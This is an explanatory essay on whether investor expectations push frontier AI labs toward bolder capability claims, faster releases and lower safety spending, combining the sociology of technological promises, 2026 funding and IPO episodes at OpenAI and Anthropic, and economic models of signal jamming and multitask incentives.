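# How investor expectations affect AI companies' capability claims, release pace and safety spending

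## How promises raise money, and what has to be explained

Frontier AI labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. This takes chips, data centers and staff, and a lab has to pay for much of it before customers pay for the result. Much of the money comes from investors, who buy a share in a future business partly because of what the lab tells them about it. Sociologists of technology use "promise" to mean a public statement about a technology's future that helps win money, staff or support. An expectation is a belief about that future that several parties share and act on.

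Once investors have paid for a promised result, the company has to deliver it, or at least seem to be on the way, before it can easily raise more money. Sociologists call this the promise-requirement cycle. In AI, the worry is that the cycle distorts what labs say, how fast they release models and how much they spend on preventing harm. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, makes a common version of this argument, that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a lab with no outside investors could still have reasons to boast about its models and release them quickly.

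### Paying for profits that do not exist yet

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company. Investors can start from last year's profit when they value a bakery with steady sales, but when a company has little or no profit, they have to start from the profit it may make later and weigh that by how likely it is.

Suppose that a lab earns nothing today, but that success would bring profits worth $2 trillion in today's money. ("Today's money" allows for the wait: a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now.) If investors give success a probability of 10%, and expect nothing otherwise, the average outcome is

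0.10 × $2 trillion = $200 billion.

Now the lab announces a new model, and investors raise the probability to 12%. The same calculation gives a value of $240 billion, which is $40 billion more than before, although the lab's earnings have not changed. If the model had disappointed investors and they had lowered the probability to 8%, the value would have fallen to $160 billion. The change in value equals the change in probability multiplied by the possible profit, so small shifts in belief matter most when the possible profit is largest. Real investors consider many outcomes and want extra reward for risk, but the basic relation still holds.

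Valuations in the AI industry do depend this heavily on expectations about the future. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in a private share sale at 20.5 times its annualized revenue run rate. That rate is itself partly a projection, because companies typically calculate it by taking revenue from a quarter, a month or a single day and extrapolating it to a full year, as Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

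Valuations can also move quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. The business is unlikely to have changed much in an afternoon. Some of the swing probably occurred because few shares are on sale on a first trading day and many people want them, so not every price movement reflects a new forecast.

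### Rounds, milestones and public offerings

A private company raises money in funding rounds by selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated valuation. The higher the valuation, the less of the company the existing owners give up. If the lab in the example raises $20 billion when investors value it at $200 billion, the new investors get 20/220 of the company, about 9.1%. At $240 billion they get 20/260, about 7.7%. Founders and earlier investors therefore gain when new investors are more optimistic.

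OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 in such a negotiation. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. If both sides expected the same eventual profit from success, investors must have thought success four-fifths as likely as OpenAI did. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. It then reduced the amount it sought to $20 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributed the cuts to weaker interest than the company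 had expected. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, with up to $9 billion still to come, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

Some investors commit a full sum at the start but pay part of it only when the company reaches a milestone, such as a completed trial, a working product or a set level of sales. This ties the promise to a test and gives a company that is short of cash a strong reason to reach the milestone, or to argue for a loose reading of it. This arrangement differs from paying in installments, as when OpenAI received its autumn money in parts while it was still looking for investors.

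In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the general public, and from then on trading on an exchange sets its share price every trading day. In the United States, the company first files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can begin by submitting a confidential draft. When Anthropic submitted its draft in June 2026, it announced only that it had the option to go public after the SEC finished its review, and that it had not set the number of shares or their price. It filed the public version on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

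The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks to potential investors. The SEC reviews the prospectus but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, so a company has reason to write more carefully there than in a product announcement. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

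### Where the labs get their money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still relies on private investors. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, and by July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, according to Deutscher. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027. By December it was aiming for the first half of that year. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also relied on private investors until its listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic had already raised $141 billion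 and still held $131 billion before the listing, against roughly $800 billion of commitments for computing power. OpenAI had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini. Both labs therefore depend on investors mainly to cover future spending.

The other labs have a parent company to pay for them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta runs its lab inside a business that depends on advertising. Such labs do not have to hold their own funding rounds, though their parents may still raise money from investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentions a Google plan to raise $80 billion for AI. Elon Musk's xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed in June. People who buy SpaceX shares are investing in both its satellite internet business and its AI segment. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz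 reports from the company's filing that in 2025 the satellite business earned an operating margin of 39%, while the AI segment lost about twice its revenue of $3.2 billion.

### Three links between investors and conduct

Outside shareholders have little power to give these companies orders. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, and Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If investor expectations affect what the companies do, they probably do so through the terms of the next fundraising or the value of the shares that founders and staff own. They could affect capability claims, release pace and safety spending, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

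*Capability claims* are public statements about what an AI system can do now or will do by some date. Investor pressure would be a good explanation if a lab made bolder claims shortly before raising money than at other times, or bolder ones in interviews than in a prospectus. The errors should also be mostly overestimates, with systems arriving later or doing less than the lab had announced. A single failed forecast is weak evidence, since people with no financial stake also make wrong predictions about technology.

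*Release pace* is how quickly a lab puts new models into use. Evidence that investors affect it would include releases that cluster before funding rounds and stock listings, or managers who cut testing short to meet a date set by the financing. Brockman said that OpenAI's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Forlini reports that in the autumn OpenAI's revenue pace stalled at about $50 billion, about 20% below internal expectations, and that the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Several AI-related shares fell on the news, although a Senate hearing on the chipmaker Nvidia was also unsettling the market. Because models affect revenue and revenue affects investors, a lab has a motive to release often, but also to release good models. The episode contains no evidence that OpenAI brought a launch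 forward to please investors.

*Safety spending* is the money, staff time or computing power that a lab uses to find, measure or reduce harm. The idea that investor expectations affect it would gain support if the safety share of a lab's budget fell as financial pressure rose, or if labs sheltered from that pressure spent more on safety than exposed labs of similar size. Investors could push safety spending in either direction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios thought this could lead some investors to discount the stock. But accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away, so an investor focused on returns might want more safety work. The choice of measure also matters, because a fast-growing lab can double its safety budget while the share of its spending that goes to safety shrinks.

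### Four rival explanations

Competition is the alternative explanation hardest to separate from investor pressure. A lab that falls behind loses customers no matter who owns it. In the weeks when OpenAI's revenue stalled, a new Google model was taking market share and Amazon released a model that anyone could download. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. If competition sets the pace, the timing of a lab's releases should track its rivals' releases more closely than its own fundraising. But the two pressures also reinforce each other. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years and argues that labs must outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment. Comparing labs that face the same rivals but get their money in different ways,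 such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could help separate the two pressures.

Founders and researchers may also believe what they say. If so, they should make the same claims to every audience, and should have made them before they could make money from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, described to Mills a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" inside the companies, which does not sound like a sales pitch. Mowshowitz, however, finds that Anthropic plays down the danger of its technology in the prospectus and tries to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did adjust its claims to its audience. Investors could also influence sincere claims through their choice of whom to fund. If they prefer optimists, the surviving labs will be run by people who are sincerely optimistic, even if nobody ever exaggerated.

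Governments and customers also make demands on AI companies. A government can delay a release by asking to examine a model first, or encourage haste, as President Trump did when he wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Business customers who find their AI bills too high look for cheaper models, which gives labs a reason to produce them whatever their shareholders think. Orders, contracts and procurement rules are documented and dated, so this explanation is easier to check than one based on sincere belief.

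Finally, a bold claim may be true. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work that the company launched in November 2026, to write 948 programs that exploit flaws in Linux and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A few years earlier, a prediction of such results would have sounded like promotion. If independent tests confirm a claim, its content needs no financial explanation. But the timing of the claim might still need one, as might the decision to publicize that result over a less flattering one.

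OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 can fit several of these accounts. In August 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In mid-September the company ruled out 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presented the decision as putting safety first. The report that investors valued the company at $300 billion less than it valued itself came three days later. Managers worried about safety might want to delay going public, but managers who expected a poor price might also wait, and would naturally prefer to talk about safety. OpenAI kept releasing models that autumn, so the delay was not part of a general halt, though a company can postpone a share sale without halting its other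 work.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Sociologists who study promises can trace, through documents and interviews, how a claim turned into an obligation. They tend to pick technologies that attracted a lot of hype, meaning that expectations rose faster than the evidence for them, so we can't infer from their cases how common the pattern is. Economic models can establish whether pressure could distort conduct even when investors are clever and suspicious, but not whether it does so in practice.

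The histories of biotechnology, nanotechnology and autonomous driving are useful because many of the promises have already come due. But each field had its own regulators and customers, so its lessons apply to AI only where the conditions match. Statistics on listed companies cover thousands of firms, which lets researchers compare those under more pressure with those under less. However, almost none of those firms resembles a frontier lab, and no frontier lab has been listed for more than a few months.

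Evidence from the labs is the most direct, but there is also the least of it. Contracts and prospectuses contain exact obligations and admissions, but lawyers worded them to limit liability. Release records give dates, but a release can coincide with a funding round by chance or because the lab was responding to a rival that week. Budgets would be the most direct evidence of safety spending, but the labs publish little about them, and one lab may count as safety work what another counts as ordinary product testing.

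## What sociologists found about promises in science and technology

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, introduced the promise-requirement cycle in his 1993 doctoral thesis. Five years later, he and Arie Rip traced it through the rise of membrane technology. These membranes are thin sheets that let some substances through and hold others back. Water companies use them to take salt out of seawater, and hospitals use them to clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Van Lente and Rip studied how people came to treat such different uses as part of one technology.

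### From a label to an obligation

The process began when a few dozen unrelated filters came to share the name "membrane technology", which allowed spokespersons to make promises about what the whole field would do for industry. Funders and companies then had to decide how to respond. A ministry might consider a research program, a chemical company might worry about its competitors' plans, and a university group might discover that its old work on filters now belonged to a promising field. Van Lente and Rip called this *mutual positioning*, because each party chooses its position partly based on the positions others have taken or seem likely to take.

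*Agenda building* means turning a broad promise into a shared list of tasks. A promise of cheap purification, for example, might become a project to make a membrane that survives hot, acidic liquids for two years. The promise is then a requirement, because the researchers have accepted money to build the membrane and the funder will check their progress. Depending on the results, people strengthen, qualify or drop the original promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and performance often shrinks from one round to the next.

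A promise can also protect the people who made it, because managers who have accepted a distant goal have a reason to tolerate a bad year. In a study of one research project at the chemical company Akzo, van Lente found that expectations shaped the project's agenda but also protected the project.

Part of van Lente and Rip's evidence came from changes in the index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which chemists used to find one another's papers. Because the indexers had no stake in promoting membranes, these changes can help date when a slogan became an ordinary category of research. But they can't show why this happened, since chemists would also have needed new index entries if membranes had simply started to work better.

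### Why doubters take part

A company can join a promised field without believing the promise. Suppose that a chemical company can start a small membrane program for $10 million, and that staying out will cost it $100 million in lost business if the field succeeds. If joining would prevent that loss, it makes sense whenever

probability of success × $100 million > $10 million,

which means at any probability above 10%. Managers who expect the field to fail four times out of five should still join. Their program then gives other companies a reason to worry about missing out, and outsiders can't tell from the spending how little the managers believed.

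Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, quote van Lente's summary of the process: "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". His best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction in the 1960s that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady, compounding rate. Chipmakers who believed it kept paying for research into smaller components, and that research helped make the prediction come true. Sociologists call such a statement *performative* because it helps bring about what it describes. Van Lente did not claim that belief was enough, as the components also had to work at the smaller size.

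Leaving a field can leave a company or research group worse off than if it had never joined. A company that closes its program writes off what it has spent, and a research group that admits it promised too much may lose its grant and its standing with the next funder. People who doubt a promise therefore have a reason to ask for more time before they say so. OpenAI would face this problem on a large scale if it lowered its growth forecasts, because it has already committed to paying for chips and data centers.

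Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes a slower way in which promises become hard to reverse. Once a technology gets early funding, engineers improve it as they learn from using it, production gets cheaper with scale, other products come to depend on it, and each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Options without early funding fall further behind, and the funded one comes to look like a necessity. Joly's example is crop research, where work on genetically modified plants crowded out work on ecological farming methods. Joly concedes that nobody can be sure whether the neglected path would have been better, which makes the argument hard to test in any single case.

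### Who believes a promise

According to Joly, a promise needs legitimacy and credibility. Legitimacy means there is a good reason for society to commit itself and give up other options. Promoters usually supply that reason by pointing to an urgent problem or to a race the country might lose, as Trump has done with AI. Credibility depends on the promoters' record and on support from specialists. A promise about a whole field is hard to check, so its credibility depends heavily on who vouches for it.

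Promoters also adapt the promise to the audience. Joly observes that they tend to present a technology as a radical break when they speak to investors, policymakers or patent offices, and as nothing unusual when people worry about its risks. People who encounter both accounts become distrustful. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's prospectus makes the company sound normal, it does not quite fit this pattern, because its readers were investors. Legal liability may explain the difference.

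How certain people are about a technology also depends on how close they are to the work behind it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems, the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers and scientists who produced the knowledge about accuracy were fairly uncertain, because they knew how much could go wrong. People who were loyal to the program and relied on its results, but did not produce them, were the least uncertain. Outsiders who were alienated from the program or committed to a rival one were the most uncertain. MacKenzie sketched this pattern as a curve based on historical research, without a measured scale.

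Many investors in AI seem to belong at the bottom of the certainty trough, where people have the fewest doubts about a technology, because they have committed money to AI but mostly never see a failed training run or an unpublished test. Some know more about the work than others. A chipmaker that invests in a lab employs people who can question the lab's engineers, while someone who owns the shares through a pension fund may know almost nothing about the models. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason to look for bad news than a loyal official in a missile program does.

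OpenAI's autumn negotiations fit poorly with the simple idea that people further from the laboratory are more confident, because the investors valued the company less than it valued itself. But buyers have a reason to sound doubtful when they bargain, and the executives who set a company's asking price are not the researchers who run its experiments. A proper test would be to ask researchers, executives and investors privately the same question about the same model.

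In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert asked how people can invest when the future is this uncertain. He argued that people facing a new technology cannot work out the odds from past cases, so they act on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat for the time being as if they were true. Unlike the story in a novel, which readers know is invented, these expectations may still turn out to be right. The more uncertain a technology's path, the more work it takes to get many people to act on the same picture. Investors who value a lab by multiplying a probability by a possible profit are doing an exact calculation with two numbers that somebody had to imagine.

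### Hype, bubbles, fraud and forecasts

Hype concerns expectations, while in a bubble, prices climb far above what an asset's later earnings can justify before collapsing. They climb partly because buyers hope to resell for more. The economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber say the climb lasts 15 to 40 months. Hype often feeds a bubble, but it can also fade slowly, or evidence can eventually support it.

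Fraud depends on what the speaker knows. A founder who tells investors that a prototype works when it failed that morning is lying, but one who sincerely expects it to work next year may be badly wrong without deceiving anyone. Honest early claims may lack proof because a new technology has too few users to show whether it pays, or because people need years to learn how to use it well.

A forecast is meant to be accurate, whereas a promise is meant to win support. That support may change the result, while a weather forecast does not change the weather. The same sentence can be either, depending on where it appears. "This model will do the work of a junior programmer by next year" is a forecast in a researcher's private notes and a promise in a pitch to investors.

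### Firms that sell judgments of promises

Investors and customers can rely on companies that sell judgments about technology promises. Pollock and Williams call these companies promissory organizations, and they studied the largest one in information technology, the Gartner Group, over several years. Gartner names new kinds of technology, ranks the companies that sell them and predicts what will happen next. The study found that these activities had very different effects.

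The product categories that industry analysts name can affect which vendors buyers choose. An English local council wanted to buy customer relationship management software, which keeps track of an organization's dealings with the public. It favored a two-year-old vendor, but Gartner's analysts in Britain and the United States had never heard of the company, and one advised against the purchase. The vendor replied that Gartner had no category for what it offered. Another analyst then met the vendor, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the company's obscurity. The council dropped the vendor anyway. It had been nervous about an unknown supplier from the start, so Gartner probably strengthened an existing doubt.

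Gartner's rankings were also influential, although people disputed them more openly. Its Magic Quadrant places technology vendors on a chart according to their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", so a vendor gets credit for its future as well as its present product. One Gartner analyst told an audience of IT managers that these two qualities should make up about half their criteria. A manager at one ranked vendor complained in an email that the company had disproved every sentence of a bad assessment but only made the analyst more negative. Gartner defended its rankings by pointing to its review process, in which as many as 16 or 17 people might examine a controversial report.

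Broad predictions got much gentler treatment. At a conference with more than 200 people in the room, a Gartner analyst put old forecasts on the screen and invited the audience to judge them. One said that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Very few people raised their hands to say that it had come true, about five years after the deadline. Another had predicted that the online Western Governors University would have a dramatic effect on higher education, and the audience laughed at the name. The analyst argued that the university had at least shaken up its competitors, and moved on. (It has since grown to well over 100,000 students.)

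This episode is evidence against part of the promise-requirement theory. Other sociologists had warned that failed expectations damage the reputations of the people who voice them, but Pollock and Williams found that a bold, loosely argued prediction could fail in public with almost no consequences. They suggest that accountability depends on the kind of promise. A ranking creates winners and losers who will contest it, while few people plan around a provocative remark about the distant future. For an AI lab, this would mean that the company is held less accountable for its chief executive's remarks about superintelligence than for the revenue forecast in its next funding round. However, Gartner sells advice about other companies' products, and a developer that misses its own target may face more serious consequences.

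Pollock and Williams argue in *After Hype* (2026) that hype has become a business in its own right. In *Hype not noise*, they contrast the "hype in the wild" of the late-1990s dot-com boom with a newer kind that companies manage deliberately. Advisers now coach start-ups for meetings with industry analysts and warn them against phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", which experienced analysts take as a bad sign. If investors have also learned to discount exaggeration, a lab may gain more from a careful claim than from an extravagant one. In that case, careful wording is weak evidence that a lab is under no pressure from investors.

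Investors can both judge promises about a technology and promote them. The innovation researchers Sjoerd Bakker and Björn Budde distinguish people who promote a technology from those who select among the promises, and they place investors in the second group. That describes investors well before they buy. After buying, they gain if others believe the promise, which gives them a reason to promote it too. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, similarly describes investment across the AI industry as both depending on hype and generating more of it. If so, a correlation between bold claims and large funding rounds does not by itself show which came first.

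### The trouble with the hype cycle

Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995. The curve shows attention to a new technology rising quickly to a peak, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing gradually as people find out what the technology is good for. Consultants sell such models to help clients decide when to invest. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine call hype a "tempting" way to characterize a field.

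The curve is less convincing as a description of how technologies develop. Critics object that it allows for too little variation and treats a technology as fixed, although users and engineers keep changing it. Rip called it "plainly wrong", while granting that it tells a plausible story. Hydrogen energy, for example, does not fit a curve with a single peak. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy in the 1970s and around 2000, and finds that both waves matched the mood of their time but had different social dynamics. The curve also has no fixed timescale, so a believer can say that any technology that hasn't recovered is still in the trough.

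Joly also objects on moral grounds. If disappointment is just a natural stage, nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it. A company whose product has failed can present the failure as a sign that recovery comes next.

Pollock and Williams argue that the hype cycle curve is worth studying, though they don't defend its accuracy. Many managers know that technologies don't always follow the curve but still use it to time their purchases. If enough of them wait for the trough to pass before buying, the curve affects the market even when it doesn't fit the technology.

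### Could the theory be wrong?

Sociologists have tended to study heavily promoted technologies, which can also make promises seem more powerful than they are. Industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation in the 1980s. Programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machines and production lines, got far less attention and arguably changed factories more. A researcher who chose cases by their publicity would study the robots and miss the controllers, which spread without grand promises.

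In a well-known defense of exaggeration, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often start ambitious projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find the ingenuity to overcome them, an effect he called the Hiding Hand. This surely happens, but projects that ran into the same difficulties and collapsed are easier to forget, so here too a collection of successes can't establish whether overconfidence helps on average.

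A deeper objection is that the theory may fit every outcome. A fulfilled promise looks self-fulfilling, and a broken one looks like hype that caused disappointment. MacKenzie's later work on financial models, which Pollock and Williams draw on, distinguishes theories that have little visible effect on a market, those that make some difference, those that make the market behave more as they describe, and those that make it behave less so. These categories are useful for labelling what happened, but together they cover every result, so no result could count against the idea that expectations matter.

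Defenders reply that case studies are meant to show how a promise works, and that other researchers can count how often it does. They also deny that promises are sufficient, since materials may not work as hoped and users or competitors may not go along. Pollock and Williams add that researchers can estimate how robust a promise is before anyone knows the outcome, by examining how people produce and defend it. These answers are reasonable, but only the last one helps make the theory testable.

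One result from within the field limits the theory. Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, studied nanotechnology in drug delivery and in organic and large-area electronics. Broad promises persuaded policymakers, but companies hesitated to invest in particular products because nobody had said clearly what customers would want, and each company waited for someone else to move first. A broad promise can therefore attract public money and still delay the promised products. This suggests a testable prediction that promises naming a product and a likely buyer should lead to more commitment than vague ones.

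The theory also implies that the promise should come before the money, and the money before the obligation. If customers were demanding a product before anyone promised it, their demand explains the obligation better. Some people who join a field should also admit in private that they doubt its promises, because under the theory, fear of missing out is enough to bring them in. If nearly everyone who joined sincerely believed the promises, that would count against this part of the theory.

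The most useful prediction for studying AI labs is that a lab that withdraws a specific, dated promise should find it harder to raise money than a similar lab that never made one. But investors might also leave because the withdrawal reveals that the technology is worse than they thought, an explanation that doesn't depend on any theory of promises. The clearest test would be a case where a lab withdraws a promise for an unrelated reason, such as a new regulation, while its technical results hold up. If the lab can still raise money on the same terms as before, the promise had not become a requirement.

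## Economic models of pressure to meet expectations

Economists study similar pressures with models. They write down what each party wants and knows, then work out what everyone will do, so a reader can trace each result to the assumption behind it. Experienced investors know that companies dress up their results and can allow for it. Economists also use these models to explain why managers might still sacrifice later value to look better today, even if doing so fools nobody.

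### Why managers distort results that fool nobody

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may boost current earnings at the expense of later ones even when investors expect them to. In the model, a company's yearly earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither investors nor managers can see the two parts separately. Investors use total earnings to forecast later earnings and set the share price accordingly.

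Managers can raise this year's earnings by, in effect, borrowing from next year's. They might spend less time on clients who would have become loyal, or charge high prices that bring in cash now but lose market share later. The first borrowed dollars cost little because managers give up only barely worthwhile projects, but each further dollar costs more. Investors can't see how much managers borrow because money spent on looking after clients, unlike a new factory, looks like any other running cost in a company's accounts.

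The managers care about long-run earnings and also about today's share price. Stein represents the second concern by a fraction π, the part of their shares that they sell at today's price. They keep borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs the company next year, r is the return that shareholders require, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly current earnings affect forecasts of later earnings. If managers sell no shares, π = 0 and the right-hand side falls to 1 + r, so they borrow nothing. For example, if r = 10%, π = 10% and α = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.83. Managers would then give up $1.83 next year to show one more dollar today, although anything above $1.10 is a waste.

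Investors expect managers to borrow, so they estimate the amount, subtract it, and get the share price right on average. But if a manager stopped borrowing, investors would still subtract the amount they expected and would undervalue the company. Economists call this *signal jamming*, which means distorting a visible measure of performance because outsiders judge by it, even when they expect the distortion. Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers never borrowed and investors never subtracted, but if investors stopped subtracting, managers would gain by borrowing.

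The weight π can stand for the threat of a takeover or the need to sell new shares. A company with plenty of cash has a lower π, so a lab that must keep raising money should face more pressure than one whose parent company can fund it. The sensitivity α can reduce that pressure. Stein argued that start-ups and biotechnology companies have less reason to inflate their earnings, because those earnings reveal little about a product that doesn't exist yet. A frontier lab's current profit or loss may be just as uninformative. But signal jamming requires only a visible result that investors use in their forecasts, and revenue growth or a new model's test scores could be that result.

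This complicates the comparison between OpenAI and labs inside larger companies. A rich parent company reduces a lab's need to sell shares, but the parent's own investors may judge the whole group by current earnings, so managers may cut research funding to protect those earnings. Stein concluded that merging a research company with a mature business could ease or worsen the problem.

The model also shows why the distortion is hard to detect. Share prices often rise when companies announce new investments, and in 1986 the economist Michael Jensen inferred from this that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market. Stein replied that managers who reject too many projects accept only especially good ones, so the price should rise even more when they announce one. Company accounts don't settle the question either, because managers who want to flatter their results will avoid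 cutting anything investors can easily measure. An AI lab under this pressure might keep a well-known safety team but shorten tests that outsiders don't hear about.

A more recent variant, in Aghamolla, Fang and Fu's *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026), describes companies whose value has just suffered a shock and whose managers know better than investors whether it will last. Managers who expect the shock to pass cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound. The strongest companies don't need to send this signal, so cuts don't necessarily increase steadily as companies get weaker.

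### A lab with 100 units to spend

A made-up example applies Stein's reasoning to safety. A lab has 100 units to spend. It puts s units into safety, which will be worth 8√s later, and the rest into visible progress, which is worth 1 per unit. The square root means that each further unit of safety work helps less than the one before. The total value is

100 − s + 8√s.

Moving one more unit into safety reduces visible progress by 1 unit and adds about 4/√s, the slope of 8√s. The lab should continue until 4/√s = 1, which gives √s = 4 and s = 16. The total value is then 84 + 32 = 116.

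Now suppose that the lab gives half its weight to today's valuation and half to its eventual value, and that investors can't see s. They can't work it out from visible progress either, because they don't know how skilled or lucky the researchers were. They therefore credit the lab with some assumed amount of safety, and the valuation rises one for one with visible progress. The lab maximizes

½ × (100 − s + assumed value of safety) + ½ × (100 − s + 8√s).

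One more unit of safety still reduces progress by 1 unit in both halves, but its benefit appears only in the second half, where it counts for ½ × 4/√s, or 2/√s. The gain equals the loss when 2/√s = 1, so s = 4.

Investors who understand the lab's position assume that it spends 4 on safety and credit it with 8√4 = 16. They correctly value it at 96 + 16 = 112, but 4 units of value are still lost.

The lab would do worse by quietly spending more on safety. If it spent 16, investors would see progress of 84, still add 16 for safety, and value the lab at 100. It would really be worth 116, but the average of the two, 108, is less than the 112 it gets by spending 4. The lab would also gain by underspending if investors trusted it to spend 16. They would credit it with 32 for safety, so by secretly spending 4 it could get a valuation of 128 and an eventual value of 112. The average, 120, is more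 than the 116 it would get by actually spending 16.

### Other causes of the same low spending

Disclosure solves this particular problem. If investors can see s, they credit the lab with the true 8√s. Both halves of the lab's objective are then the same, so it chooses s = 16 however much it cares about today's valuation.

That result requires the company to bear all the harm from unsafe models. If half the benefit of safety instead goes to outsiders, such as people who would otherwise have been hurt by a misused model and never compensated, the company is worth 100 − s + 4√s to investors, even though they see every unit of s. One more unit of safety brings the company 2/√s and costs 1, so it chooses s = 4 again, and fully informed shareholders approve. A lab also chooses 4 if it sincerely believes safety work is half as useful as it is and its investors agree.

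| Situation | Lab's gain from one more unit of safety | Chosen s | Chosen s if investors see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 4/√s | 16 | 16 |
| Half the weight on valuation, spending hidden | 2/√s | 4 | 16 |
| Company captures half the benefit | 2/√s | 4 | 4 |
| Lab and investors think safety half as useful | 2/√s | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden spending, and company captures half the benefit | 1/√s | 1 | 4 |

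Someone who knew only that a lab spends 4 on safety could not tell whether the cause was investor pressure, harm to outsiders or an honest mistake. The remedies also differ. Making the company pay for all the harm it causes would help in the third row of the table, while better evidence about what safety research achieves would help in the fourth.

Researchers can learn more from how spending responds to a change in circumstances than from its level. If a new disclosure rule raised spending from 4 to 16, spending had probably been low because investors couldn't see it. If spending dropped before a share sale and recovered afterward, that would suggest that concern about the valuation caused the drop. But researchers need the spending figures to run these tests, and they usually can't get figures that investors can't see.

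### Work that nobody can measure

The way managers pay staff can create the same distortion inside a company. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They mostly assume that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other. When the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, the worker therefore gains by moving hours to it from other tasks.

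Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the test covers. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Factory workers paid by the piece may similarly produce more pieces of lower quality, or neglect their machines.

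Holmstrom and Milgrom found that if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus for it. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes for the same time. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

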